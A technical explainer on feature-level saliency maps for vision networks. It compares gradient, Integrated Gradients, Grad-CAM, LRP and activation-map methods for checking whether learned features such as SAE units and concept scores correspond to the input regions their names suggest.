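# Feature-level saliency maps: checking whether a network's learned features correspond to regions of the input

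## What a feature-level saliency map shows

A feature-level saliency map scores every part of an input, such as a pixel, an image patch or a word-piece, by how much it contributed to one internal quantity of a neural network. Researchers often name these quantities, reporting for example that one unit detects wings and another responds to golf balls. A map lets them compare the name with the part of the input that produced the number. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) calls one such technique "feature-level saliency mapping". Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the guide to a software library of such methods, calls the same operation "neuron attribution".

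A network that identifies birds from photographs may compute a list of scores with human-readable names, such as "leg colour", before it outputs a species. The "leg colour" score can be accurate without depending on the legs in the photograph. Birds of one species mostly have legs of the same colour, so a network that recognises the species from the head can get the leg colour right. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) presents saliency maps for the scores of such networks, and the maps for "leg colour" did not pick out the legs. To tell whether this means the score doesn't depend on the legs, we need to know exactly what the maps measure.

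### The parts of a network that people map

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. In a convolutional network, a layer slides small filters across the image. The outputs of one filter form a channel, a two-dimensional grid with one number for each position.

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) uses a ViT-B/16, which has a 14 × 14 grid of patch tokens and one extra token, CLS, that doesn't correspond to any location in the image. Classifiers commonly use the CLS token as a summary of the whole image. Self-attention in each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, so after several layers the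 token for a patch of sky may contain a lot of information about a bird elsewhere in the image.

Single entries of these vectors often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train afterwards to rewrite each vector as a few active units out of many. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one on the patch vectors of a vision transformer. It computes

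z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where x is the vector at one patch, W, b and c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second learned matrix rebuilds x from z. Training penalises the error of the rebuilt vector and also the total activity in z, which keeps most units at zero. Their SAE has 24,576 units, 32 times as many as the vector has entries, and one of them turned out to be active on blue feathers.

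In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), unlike in an SAE, people choose what each unit stands for before training. One part of the model, g, maps the image to a list of concept scores, and another part, f, predicts the label from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). During training, each score is fitted to a concept label that people supplied. CBM researchers usually test on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and normally use 112 of its yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The "leg colour" score is a group of these concept scores, one per colour. Margeloiu and colleagues made a single map for each such group by combining the maps of its members, for instance by averaging them.

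A latent feature is any neuron, channel, direction in a layer's vector space, SAE unit or concept score that someone interprets as representing something. Its activation is its value on a given input, or at one position of that input.

### Which number, and compared with what

An SAE unit in a ViT-B/16 has 196 activations per image, one for each patch. A saliency map can explain only one number at a time, so whoever draws it has to choose a target scalar, which may be the activation at one patch, or the maximum or sum over all patches. If both wings of a bird activate a wing unit, a map for the maximum explains the response at one wing, whereas a map for the sum credits the evidence behind both. Two maps of the same feature can therefore disagree because they explain different numbers. This choice doesn't arise for features with only one value per image, such as concept scores and the SAE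 units that Flovik trained on a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, using vectors taken after the network had averaged over positions.

A contribution also needs something to compare against. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame an event on a cause have in mind what would have happened without it, and they build that comparison into their definition. Their definition concerns a network's final prediction, but it carries over unchanged to a target scalar φ. Given an input x with parts x₁ to xₙ and a reference input x′, an attribution is a list of numbers a₁ to aₙ in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to φ(x) relative to x′. The reference input is the baseline. It stands for "nothing there", and in practice it is a black, blurred or average image, or a padding token in a text. Some methods have the further property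 of completeness:

a₁ + … + aₙ = φ(x) − φ(x′)

If "leg colour: black" scores 0.9 on the photograph and 0.1 on the baseline, the pixel scores of a complete method sum to 0.8. The choice of baseline can distort this very example. Legs that are pure black are identical to a black baseline, so a method that works by comparing each pixel with its baseline value finds no difference there to give credit for. (Methods that use only the gradient, the effect of a tiny change at each pixel, have no explicit baseline and a different set of troubles.)

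Comparing a map with a feature's label requires two more terms. The driving region is the part of the input that affects the feature's activation when altered. The named region is the part a person would point to for the label, such as the legs for "leg colour" or the wing for "wing pattern". Neither region depends on any map, because the network determines the first and people determine the second.

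### Where, why and to what effect

People who look inside networks ask three questions about a latent feature, and an answer to one easily passes for an answer to another.

An activation map shows where in the image a feature is active. It is the grid of the feature's activations at all positions, stretched to the size of the image. Making one takes little compute and requires no attribution method, but it works only for features that have a value at each position, which excludes the concept scores of an ordinary CBM.

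A feature-level saliency map shows which part of the input caused a feature to activate, and this can be somewhere other than where the activation appears. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe an SAE unit that they labelled "Despair". On one photograph, its highest activation is on a patch of bare floor in the background, so anyone naming the unit from its activation map would have called it a floor detector. When they traced that activation back to the input, they found that it came from a heap of spilled pills, because self-attention had carried information about the pills to the floor token. They report that the unit activates only when spilled pills and a frowning face occur together.

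It is less certain how common such displaced features are. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 units at each layer of a large vision transformer by eye, and found few displaced units before layer 9 and about 14% at layer 22. They counted a unit as displaced when its activation map disagreed with their own attribution map, so the figures depend on the attribution map being right.

Convolutional networks have a milder form of the problem. The activation at one position of a channel can depend only on a window of the image, but in deep networks that window may span most of the image. The part that influences the activation in practice, called the effective receptive field, is often smaller, but it has to be measured.

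To test whether a feature affects the network's output, the experimenter has to intervene on the feature itself. Stevens and colleagues took a photograph that their classifier labelled "blue jay" and lowered the activation of the "blue feathers" unit. They then rebuilt the patch vectors from the altered SAE units, added back the SAE's original reconstruction error, and ran the rest of the network. The label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. This is good evidence that the unit matters for the classification of that image, but it does not show which pixels made the unit active. Conversely, a "leg colour" score can depend only on the legs without affecting the species prediction.

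*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction between the causes of a component's activation and its downstream effects, and recommends describing both. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats "input-based" and "output-based" explanations as different problems that may need different evaluation methods.

The saliency maps most people have seen show which pixels led a network to a class output, such as "church". A feature-level map instead shows which pixels activated a learned feature. Flovik produces one with a small change to Grad-CAM, a standard method for class maps, by replacing the class score with the activation of a latent feature. In his example, the network labels a picture of a church and a golf ball "church", and the class map concentrates on the church tower. Separate maps for the most active SAE units show one unit that corresponds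 to the church building, one to the golf ball and one to the tower. The network had therefore detected the golf ball, although the class map didn't show it. For the bird classifier, a class map with bright legs is likewise poor evidence about the "leg colour" score, since the leg pixels may have affected the species prediction through some other score.

### What "this feature corresponds to that region" claims

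If someone shows a map in which the legs are bright and says that the "leg colour" score corresponds to the legs, they are making several claims at once.

One claim is that the map is faithful, meaning that the bright pixels are the ones that would change the feature's activation if they were altered. Faithfulness depends on the method and the network, not on whether the feature is labeled "leg". A faithful map may be ugly or puzzling.

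A feature is grounded when the region that drives its score matches the region its label names. A saliency map can be faithful even when the feature is not grounded, for example when the score for "leg colour" follows the shape of the head. Grounding is a loose notion because some labels have no clear region. "Despair" has none, and for a bird's overall size the whole outline is a reasonable answer.

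The last claim is that the match holds across inputs. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) notes that a saliency map explains one sample and one model, so a single map cannot show that a unit detects legs in all photographs. Choosing the examples with the highest activations does not solve this problem. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest range of a neuron's activations accounts for a very small share of its causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs.

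The most important inputs to check are those in which the thing a feature is named after is absent. In the version of CUB that CBM researchers use, every photograph of a species has the same labels, settled by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared these labels with what annotators recorded for each photograph and found agreement on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Some of the mismatches are photographs labelled with a leg colour although no legs are visible. A network that matches the label on such a photograph must be using something other than the legs, and training has rewarded it for that. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) had already made the point that a model trained on labels of this kind learns the species' list of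 attributes without learning whether an attribute is visible. For a photograph without visible legs, the activation itself is more informative than any map of it, because a high score shows that the score does not depend on seeing legs.

### Bad feature or bad map

If the map for "leg colour" misses the legs, the feature may be bad because its score depends on something else, or the map may be bad because the method failed to show that the score depends on the legs. A gradient-based method can fail in this way when the score has levelled off near its maximum, because tiny changes to the leg pixels then barely affect the score, even though those pixels raised it in the first place.

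Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, but they also suspect that existing saliency methods may be ill-equipped for concept bottlenecks. All three methods they tried missed the legs. However, the methods were plain gradients and two ways of averaging or accumulating gradients, so they could easily share a fault, and their agreement is weaker support for the conclusion than it looks.

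Sundararajan and colleagues had the same difficulty with class maps. No empirical test they could think of separated faults in the model from faults in the attribution method or artefacts of altering the image, so they turned to axioms. They also describe a map that credits both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf under it. The leaf may have helped the network, in which case the map was right and the region a person would have drawn was too narrow.

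What counts as a "bad feature" depends on the kind of feature. A concept score that doesn't depend on the legs fails to measure what it was designed to measure. An SAE unit isn't designed to represent a particular concept, so a mismatch usually means that someone labeled it wrongly, which can be fixed by renaming the unit.

A map that does highlight the legs is open to the same doubt. A method that traces the outline of whatever is in the picture will highlight every bird's legs for every concept, so it will appear to work.

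No single kind of evidence tests the whole chain of claims. Proofs and worked arithmetic can show that a method is unfaithful even on networks simple enough to calculate by hand. Scrambling a network's weights tests a minimum condition for faithfulness, because a map that stays the same afterwards cannot be describing what the network learned. Experimenters can measure faithfulness directly, at least in constructed cases, by planting the answer so that they know the driving region in advance. Removing or inserting parts of real images also tests faithfulness, though networks may react oddly to damaged pictures. Blurring the legs and watching the score, as Saralajew and colleagues did with bird parts, checks the driving region without any map. Overlap between a map and a region that people have marked is evidence of grounding only if the map is faithful. Photographs in which the named part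 is hidden or out of frame test whether the match holds across inputs. Experiments with human participants measure whether a map helps its viewers reach correct conclusions, which it may fail to do even when every claim about the feature is true. Suppressing the feature inside the network shows whether it affects the output, but not whether it corresponds to the legs.

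## Maps computed by a backward pass

Most feature-level saliency maps come from a backward pass. The researcher computes a feature's activation, then works back through the network layer by layer until every pixel has a score. Training a network uses the same operation, backpropagation, so every deep-learning library includes it. Researchers invented most of the methods for class scores, but the formulas work just as well when the target scalar φ is a latent feature instead.

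### From the activation to the pixels

To explain a "leg colour: black" score, the researcher runs the photograph through the network and stores the values that each layer produces. This forward pass can stop at the concept score, because later layers have no influence on it. The backward pass starts at the score with the number 1. Moving down one layer at a time, it computes how fast φ would change if each unit's value rose slightly. For a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, write the rule as

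R_k = Σ_j w_kj R_j if x_k > 0, and R_k = 0 otherwise

where x_k is the value of unit k, w_kj is its weight to unit j in the layer above, and R_j is the number already computed for j. An inactive ReLU blocks the signal, because a slight change to its input leaves its output at zero. The numbers that arrive at the pixels are the gradient of φ. One backward pass takes a small multiple of the time of a forward pass, however many pixels the image has.

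A feature with many activations per image requires choosing φ before the backward pass can start. For example, a row of four pixels might have values 1, 1, 2 and 1, and a channel might have two positions. The left position computes 2x₁ + x₂ and the right computes 2x₃ + x₄, so the activations are 3 and 5.

| Target scalar | Value | Gradient at the four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Left position | 3 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
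| Maximum | 5 | 0, 0, 2, 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |

The map for the maximum gives the left pair of pixels a score of zero, although they activate the channel too. If x₁ rose above 2, the left position would have the higher activation, and all the nonzero scores would move to the left pair. The map for the sum is more stable, but if a channel can take negative values, these cancel positive ones in the sum.

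The choice between the sum and the maximum also matters in real networks. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, used both to pick the images that best represent a channel of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. For one channel, the sum selected maritime scenes, while the maximum selected mostly the long-haired legs of dogs. For another, the sum selected round shapes and the colour orange, while the maximum selected bow ties and neckties. For each channel, a different scalar was misleading about how the network used it.

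After the backward pass, each pixel in a colour image has three scores, one for each colour value, and the researcher has to merge them, for instance by adding them. Some people also remove negative scores, or divide the map by its largest score before colouring it. Dividing makes the map of a barely active feature look as vivid as the map of a strongly active one.

### Gradients and averages of gradients

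The plain gradient uses the result of the backward pass directly:

aᵢ = ∂φ/∂xᵢ

The gradient of a feature's activation with respect to the input shows which pixels affect the activation most when changed slightly. It measures sensitivity, and the scores do not add up to the activation. The maps also tend to be noisy, with no clear region standing out.

Gradient times input multiplies each score by the pixel's value:

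aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂φ/∂xᵢ

This needs no extra passes. Achtibat and colleagues describe it as a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the network as linear around the image. The four-pixel channel is linear, so its scores for the sum are 2, 1, 4 and 1, which add up to exactly 8. A pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero, whatever its gradient. Which colour this affects depends on how users prepare their images. If they subtract the average colour first, as is common, zero means an average grey, not black.

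SmoothGrad reduces the noise by adding random disturbances ε₁ to εₙ to the image and averaging the gradients:

aᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂φ(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

It needs n forward and n backward passes. If φ is a maximum over positions, the noise can move the maximum to another position, so the average may mix maps of different activations. Fixing the position beforehand prevents this.

Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline x′. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, adds up the gradients along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each pixel has travelled. For a feature z the score of pixel i is

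aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line, typically a few dozen to a few hundred, so the method needs m forward and backward passes. The scores add up to z(x) − z(x′), a property called completeness, because each aᵢ is the part of the change in z that comes from moving pixel i. An example is z = x₁ · x₂, with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros. At the point α the two gradients are 3α and 2α, so their averages are 1.5 and 1, and both pixels score 3. The total is 6, which equals the activation. Gradient times input would give each pixel 6, for a total of 12. With a real network, a gap between the sum of the scores and z(x) − z(x′) shows that m was too small.

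Sundararajan and colleagues observe that for class scores, one can usually find a baseline where the prediction is close to zero, but this may not be true of a latent feature. A unit that responds to darkness could be more active on a black baseline than on the photograph, and the scores would then sum to a negative number. It is therefore worth computing z(x′) before mapping a feature. Some people average the method over several baselines, and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then sum to the activation minus its mean over those baselines.

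Two other properties make the method convenient for features. The first is implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same z for every image get the same maps, even if their layers differ. The second is linearity. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022) explains that the map of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their maps, so if a direction in a layer combines two neurons, its map can be built from theirs.

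Several sets of such properties lead only to Integrated Gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path from baseline to image in advance. The proofs therefore don't show that Integrated Gradients is the only correct method, and a researcher can prefer another path without making a mathematical mistake.

### Changing what passes through a ReLU

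Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also use one forward and one backward pass. They differ from the plain gradient only in how the backward pass handles a ReLU. The plain gradient lets the backward signal through if the unit was active in the forward pass. Deconvolution lets it through if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active. Guided backpropagation lets it through when both conditions hold.

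| Value entering the ReLU | Signal from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rectified Gradient, a later variant, multiplies the unit's value by the signal and lets the signal through only if the product exceeds a chosen threshold. These maps look cleaner than gradient maps. But discarding negative signals removes the influence of anything that lowered the activation, so the scores are no longer gradients of φ and do not add up to it. Guided backpropagation can also partly reproduce the input image, regardless of which feature it is meant to explain.

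### Grad-CAM aimed at a feature

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer below the feature. Let A_kp be the activation of that layer's channel k at position p. The method averages the gradient of φ over all positions to get one weight per channel, and then adds up the channels with these weights:

α_k = average over p of ∂φ/∂A_kp

map at p = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_kp)

The map has one score per position in the layer, often only a 7 × 7 grid, and software stretches it to the size of the image. Computing it takes one forward pass and a short backward pass.

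For some features, the result is hardly a saliency map, because it shows where the channels that feed the feature are active but does not trace those channels back to the pixels. This happens when an SAE unit takes each channel's average over all positions as input, as in Flovik's church and golf ball example, and its encoder is one weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Whenever the unit is active, α_k is then proportional to the encoder's weight for channel k, so the map is the unit's own weighted sum computed separately at each position.

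### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the activation itself and divides it among the units below. The share that each unit receives is its relevance. Suppose unit j adds up contributions z_ij = a_i w_ij, where a_i is the value of input i and w_ij its weight, and z_j is their total. The basic rule sends input i the amount

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

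and the relevance of i is the sum of what it receives from all units above. If two inputs with values 2 and 1 have weights 3 and −1, their contributions are 6 and −1, and z_j is 5. When a relevance of 5 arrives at j, the inputs get 6 and −1. ReLUs pass relevance down unchanged. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores sum to φ, as long as the network has no constant terms (biases), which absorb part of it.

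In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input, because z_j equals the activation of unit j wherever the unit receives relevance, and dividing by z_j cancels that activation. In practice, LRP differs from gradient times input because it uses other rules. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z_j is close to zero and the shares can become very large. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small number to the denominator. The flat rule gives every connected input an equal share, regardless of values and weights. Achtibat and colleagues use it to find a unit's receptive field, since every pixel that could influence the unit gets a positive score.

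Users often apply different LRP rules to different parts of the network. Zennit is a library for such methods, and its *Getting started* guide explains that it replaces the gradient of each layer with the LRP rule, so one backward pass is enough, as with the plain gradient. The drawback of choosing rules this way is that the map depends on the rules and on how the layers are built. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists LRP among the methods that lack implementation invariance and SmoothGrad among those that have it.

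Transformers need further rules because the basic rule assumes fixed weights, whereas self-attention multiplies the token vectors by mixing proportions that also depend on the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early LRP code for transformers redistributed relevance only through the attention blocks, not through the feed-forward blocks, which are the other large component.

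AttnLRP has rules for attention, normalisation and the other nonlinear steps. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes this kind of calculation as

R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃φ

where ∇̃φ is a gradient computed with the changed rules and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The whole calculation takes one backward pass. LXT's *Quickstart*, the tutorial for an AttnLRP library, describes this form as identical to the original method but more efficient.

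Writing LRP rules for each new architecture is laborious. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version that uses the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software records during a forward pass, instead of relying on a list of layer types.

LRP can start at any unit. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) had already adapted it to measure the relevance between any two neurons of a transformer. Achtibat and colleagues started maps at a channel whose most activating images included a bird with a striking red dot on its head and a drill giving off a blue spark. They admit that these details distracted them. The maps instead highlighted the stripes on the bird's breast and hair-like sparks beside the drill. If the maps are faithful, "stripes" is a much better guess at the channel's meaning than anything to do with the red dot.

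### Conditioning a class map on one channel

Achtibat and colleagues introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) to find out which pixels contributed to a class score by way of a particular hidden channel. The method starts an ordinary LRP pass at the class score and runs it down to the channel's layer. There it sets the relevance of every other channel to zero, and the remaining relevance continues to the pixels. The formula is the basic rule with a mask:

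R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j

In the chosen layer, m_j is 1 for units in the channel and 0 for all others. In the other layers it is always 1. Computing a map for one channel takes a single backward pass.

The scores add up to the channel's share of the class score, at least when the rules conserve relevance. For a picture that the network labels "dog", Achtibat and colleagues compare a channel for fur with one for eyes. The separate maps show that the fur channel has more total relevance, but it is spread over many pixels, while the eye channel's relevance is concentrated on a few. The ordinary class map is therefore bright at the eye, which makes the eye seem to matter most.

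A CRP map and a map of the channel alone use the same calculation below the channel's layer but start it from different values. The CRP map starts from the relevances R_p that came down from the class score to each position p in the channel. The map of the channel alone starts from the channel's activations z_p and does not involve any class. Since LRP scores are proportional to the starting value, conditioning on a class multiplies the contribution of each active position by R_p / z_p.

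Suppose a "red spot" channel has an activation of 4 on both a bird's head and a berry, and the backward pass from the class score assigns a relevance of 3 to the head and 0 to the berry. The map of the channel alone shows both objects, while the class-conditioned map shows only the head. Someone who saw only the second map might conclude that the channel detects red heads, when it detects red spots of any kind. A feature with one value per image, such as an ordinary concept score, has no positions to reweight, so conditioning on a class can only strengthen or weaken its map, reverse its signs, or erase it.

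Achtibat and colleagues show the difference in a network they trained on bird photographs. Two channels in its first layer respond strongly to green. On an image with green and yellow parts, the relevance map of one channel peaks on a green patch and that of the other on a yellow patch. First-layer weights act directly on colours, so one can check this by reading them. Both channels favour green, but the first suppresses red and the second suppresses blue, so only the second responds strongly to yellow. Activation maps would have made the two channels look alike. In one channel of an intermediate ResNet layer, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between the neurons' average activation and their average relevance, so the most active neurons were often not the most relevant.

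CRP has also been used on models other than photograph classifiers. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) applies the same mask to models that outline or locate objects. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses it on a network that takes genetic sequences as input and has an output for each cell type. Its maps show which bases contribute to a given cell type's output through a given filter. These maps help describe how the network reaches an output, but testing whether a filter's name is right requires a map that isn't conditioned on the class.

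Similar terms can describe different measurements. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* describes how to obtain relevance values for every neuron of a language model. Its example starts the backward pass at the score of the most likely next word, so the values measure how much each neuron mattered for that prediction, not which words of the prompt activated the neuron.

### Features without a class

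Many networks have no classes at all. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each input into a short latent vector with its encoder and to rebuild the input from that vector with its decoder. Brocki and Chung make maps for directions in this latent space. They average the latent vectors of images that have an attribute, such as a smile, and subtract the average for images that lack it. The difference is the concept vector z_c. For an image with latent vector zᵢ, the concept score is the dot product of the two, and the map is its gradient with respect to each pixel p:

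S = z_c · zᵢ

M_p = ∂S/∂p

No part of the VAE has to predict the attribute, although someone has to label the images that define the direction.

They tried this on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces, using 2,000 images per attribute. They used guided backpropagation and Rectified Gradient instead of the plain gradient. The maps for hats and eyebrows highlighted the expected regions. For smiles, guided backpropagation emphasised the mouth and chin, while Rectified Gradient emphasised the teeth and cheeks. Both methods used the same VAE and concept score, so this difference comes entirely from the backward rule.

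The maps could miss dark features and highlight unrelated bright ones. The map for eyeglasses highlighted the region around the eyes but not the glasses themselves, and the map for hats also highlighted teeth and part of a racket. To find out whether the concept scores or the maps were to blame, Brocki and Chung pasted black squares into some photographs and blue squares into others, and made a concept vector for each color. Both scores clearly separated images with a square from images without one, but the map highlighted the blue square and only parts of the black square's edges. This showed that the problem with dark features was in the map.

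They did not establish the exact cause, but it may lie in their formulas for both methods, which give a unit whose value is zero a score of zero. If the code applies the same condition to the pixels, a black pixel with the value zero can never be highlighted. The effect also weakens another of their results, in which maps for mouse brain tissue highlighted the regions where the genes in question were most active. A method that favours large input values would tend to highlight these regions anyway.

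*Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders* (2019) computes a saliency map for each dimension of the latent vector, rather than for a direction that combines dimensions. It backpropagates from each dimension's activation to a convolutional layer and combines the gradients there into a map, much as Grad-CAM does. The method needs no labels, but the viewer has to work out what each dimension means.

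Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, start from the same difficulty. If nobody knows what the dimensions mean, there is no good reason to map one and not another. They therefore explain the whole vector f(x) at once. They hold it fixed and measure how well the vector of a changing image x̃ matches it, using the inner product

g(x̃) = f(x)₁ f(x̃)₁ + … + f(x)_d f(x̃)_d

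This is a single number, so any of the usual methods can attribute it to pixels. If f(x) is (3, 0, 1) and the method is linear, the result is three times the map of the first unit plus the map of the third. Inactive units contribute nothing, and the method computes one map instead of d. With a complete method, the scores add up to the squared length of f(x) minus a constant that depends on the baseline. For Integrated Gradients, this constant is the inner product of f(x) with the baseline image's feature vector.

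This kind of map describes the representation as a whole, so it cannot test whether a particular feature is named correctly. Crabbé and van der Schaar also examined single units, in VAEs whose training encourages each unit to represent a different property of the image. They trained 120 VAEs on handwritten digits and another 120 on dSprites, a set of simple shapes. They looked closely at the VAE whose units had the least similar maps, but even those maps were hard to interpret. One unit's map highlighted the interior of a square in one image and the edges of a square in another.

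Stronger pressure to separate the properties did not reliably separate the maps. The maps of different units became slightly less similar for digits but more similar for shapes. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest this is because a shape's position and size, though different properties, can both be read from its edges. Two units can therefore represent different things and still have the same driving region. A saliency map can show that a unit depends on the edges of a square, but not whether the unit represents position or size.

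### Through a sparse autoencoder into the host model

An SAE unit sits outside the network it describes, so the backward pass must first go through the SAE's encoder, but not its decoder, to reach the host model. At a given patch, the unit's activation is z = ReLU(w · (h − b) + c), where h is the patch's vector in the host model, w holds the unit's encoder weights, and b and c are constants. When the unit is active, the gradient of z with respect to h is w. The encoder treats each patch separately, so the gradient at that layer is w at the chosen patch and zero at all others. The backward pass then continues through the host model as it would for any other feature.

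The signal spreads at the first attention layer below, where every patch that contributed to the mixture receives a share. Han and colleagues traced their "Despair" unit to the spilled pills in this way, using AttnLRP for the steps inside the transformer. They also tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a method based on covering patches. AttnLRP's rankings did best in a test where the researchers inserted patches into a blank image and measured how the unit's activation recovered.

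While a unit is active, its gradient map is the same as the map of the direction w, as Brocki and Chung define it, because neither the constants nor the ReLU changes the slope. When the unit is inactive, the map is zero everywhere and doesn't show why the unit did not respond. One can investigate this by using the value before the ReLU as the target scalar. The constants do affect Integrated Gradients. The unit is often inactive on a blank baseline and stays inactive along the first part of the path, so the scores come only from the part where the weighted sum exceeds the threshold.

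Each target scalar needs its own backward pass, or several with an averaging method. If a unit is active on all 196 patches of a ViT-B/16, mapping each activation separately takes 196 passes, while mapping their sum takes one. However, if the unit responds to one object at some patches and a different object at others, the map of the sum shows both objects but not which patches responded to which.

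## Maps computed from activations and by covering parts of the input

Some ways of mapping a feature don't require gradients. An activation map takes one forward pass. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the feature's activation changes, so it takes hundreds or thousands of passes. A third option is to design the network so that each feature depends on only a small part of the image. The activation map then also reliably shows which part of the image caused the activation.

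### From a grid of activations to a picture

An activation map comes from a small grid, for example 13 × 13, so software usually enlarges it by interpolating between neighbouring values. Many people then keep only the region above a threshold. Depending on the threshold, that region can range from a few small spots to most of the photograph, so its apparent size is partly the researcher's choice. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) matches units to concepts by how well such regions overlap with labelled objects, and leaves out units with an overlap below 4%. For vision transformers, people often skip the interpolation and shade each patch by the unit's activation there, as Stevens and colleagues do.

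Laying the grid over the photograph assumes that position (i, j) in a deep layer holds information about position (i, j) in the image. If this is false, the map still correctly shows where in the grid the feature is active, but the objects under the bright spots may be unrelated to that activity.

### Receptive fields in convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, the assumption is partly true by design. With 3 × 3 filters, a position in the first layer depends on a 3 × 3 window of pixels, and one in the second layer depends on a 5 × 5 window. This window, called the theoretical receptive field, is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide after n layers of k × k filters. It grows much faster if some layers skip positions (subsampling). Away from the borders, it is centred on the matching point of the image.

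Pixels in the window do not all have the same influence, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed by calculating the gradient of a unit with respect to each pixel. The reason is easiest to see in a row of pixels with filters of width 2 and all weights equal to 1. After four layers, a unit depends on five pixels, and the numbers of paths from these pixels to the unit are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. The central pixel has six times the influence of the outermost ones. As layers are added, the pattern approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of

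√(n(k² − 1) / 12)

The bell curve's width therefore grows with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical window grows linearly. The table shows this for filters of width 3, counting pixels within two standard deviations of the centre as the effective receptive field.

| Layers | Theoretical width | Effective width |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 pixels | about 15 pixels |
| 80 | 161 pixels | about 29 pixels |

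The derivation holds for networks without ReLUs. Luo and colleagues extend it to random weights, and to ReLUs by assuming that the gradients are independent of the weights. When they measured untrained networks of different depths, the effective width grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

Training changes the weights and enlarges the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a network to outline objects in street scenes, with a theoretical field of 505 pixels in its top layer. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. The network's output grid has one position for every 16 pixels, so an activation map from that layer would place an activation in a 16-pixel cell although it depends on a region about nine times as wide. The map would show roughly the right location but make the region look much smaller than it is.

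An average field also doesn't show what drove a unit in one particular photograph. A unit centred on a bird's neck may be responding to the beak. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, therefore calculate a separate field for each image. For convolutional networks, they do this without gradients below the last layer, by splitting the vector at each position into contributions from the positions in the layer below. If position j has the vector v, and position i contributes v̂ᵢ to it, the share of i is

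μᵢ = (v̂ᵢ · v) / (v · v)

For example, if v = (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) from the left and (0, 4) from the right, the shares are 9/25 and 16/25, which sum to 1. Passing the shares down layer by layer gives every pixel a score. The shares are computed for the whole vector, so all channels at a position get the same map, which limits the method's use for checking feature names.

### Attention moves information between positions

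Self-attention isn't limited to a local window, so a token in the first layer can take in information from the opposite corner of the image. The assumption that a token corresponds to its own patch often holds anyway, because each layer adds its result to the token's existing vector rather than replacing it, which lets the token keep much of its original content.

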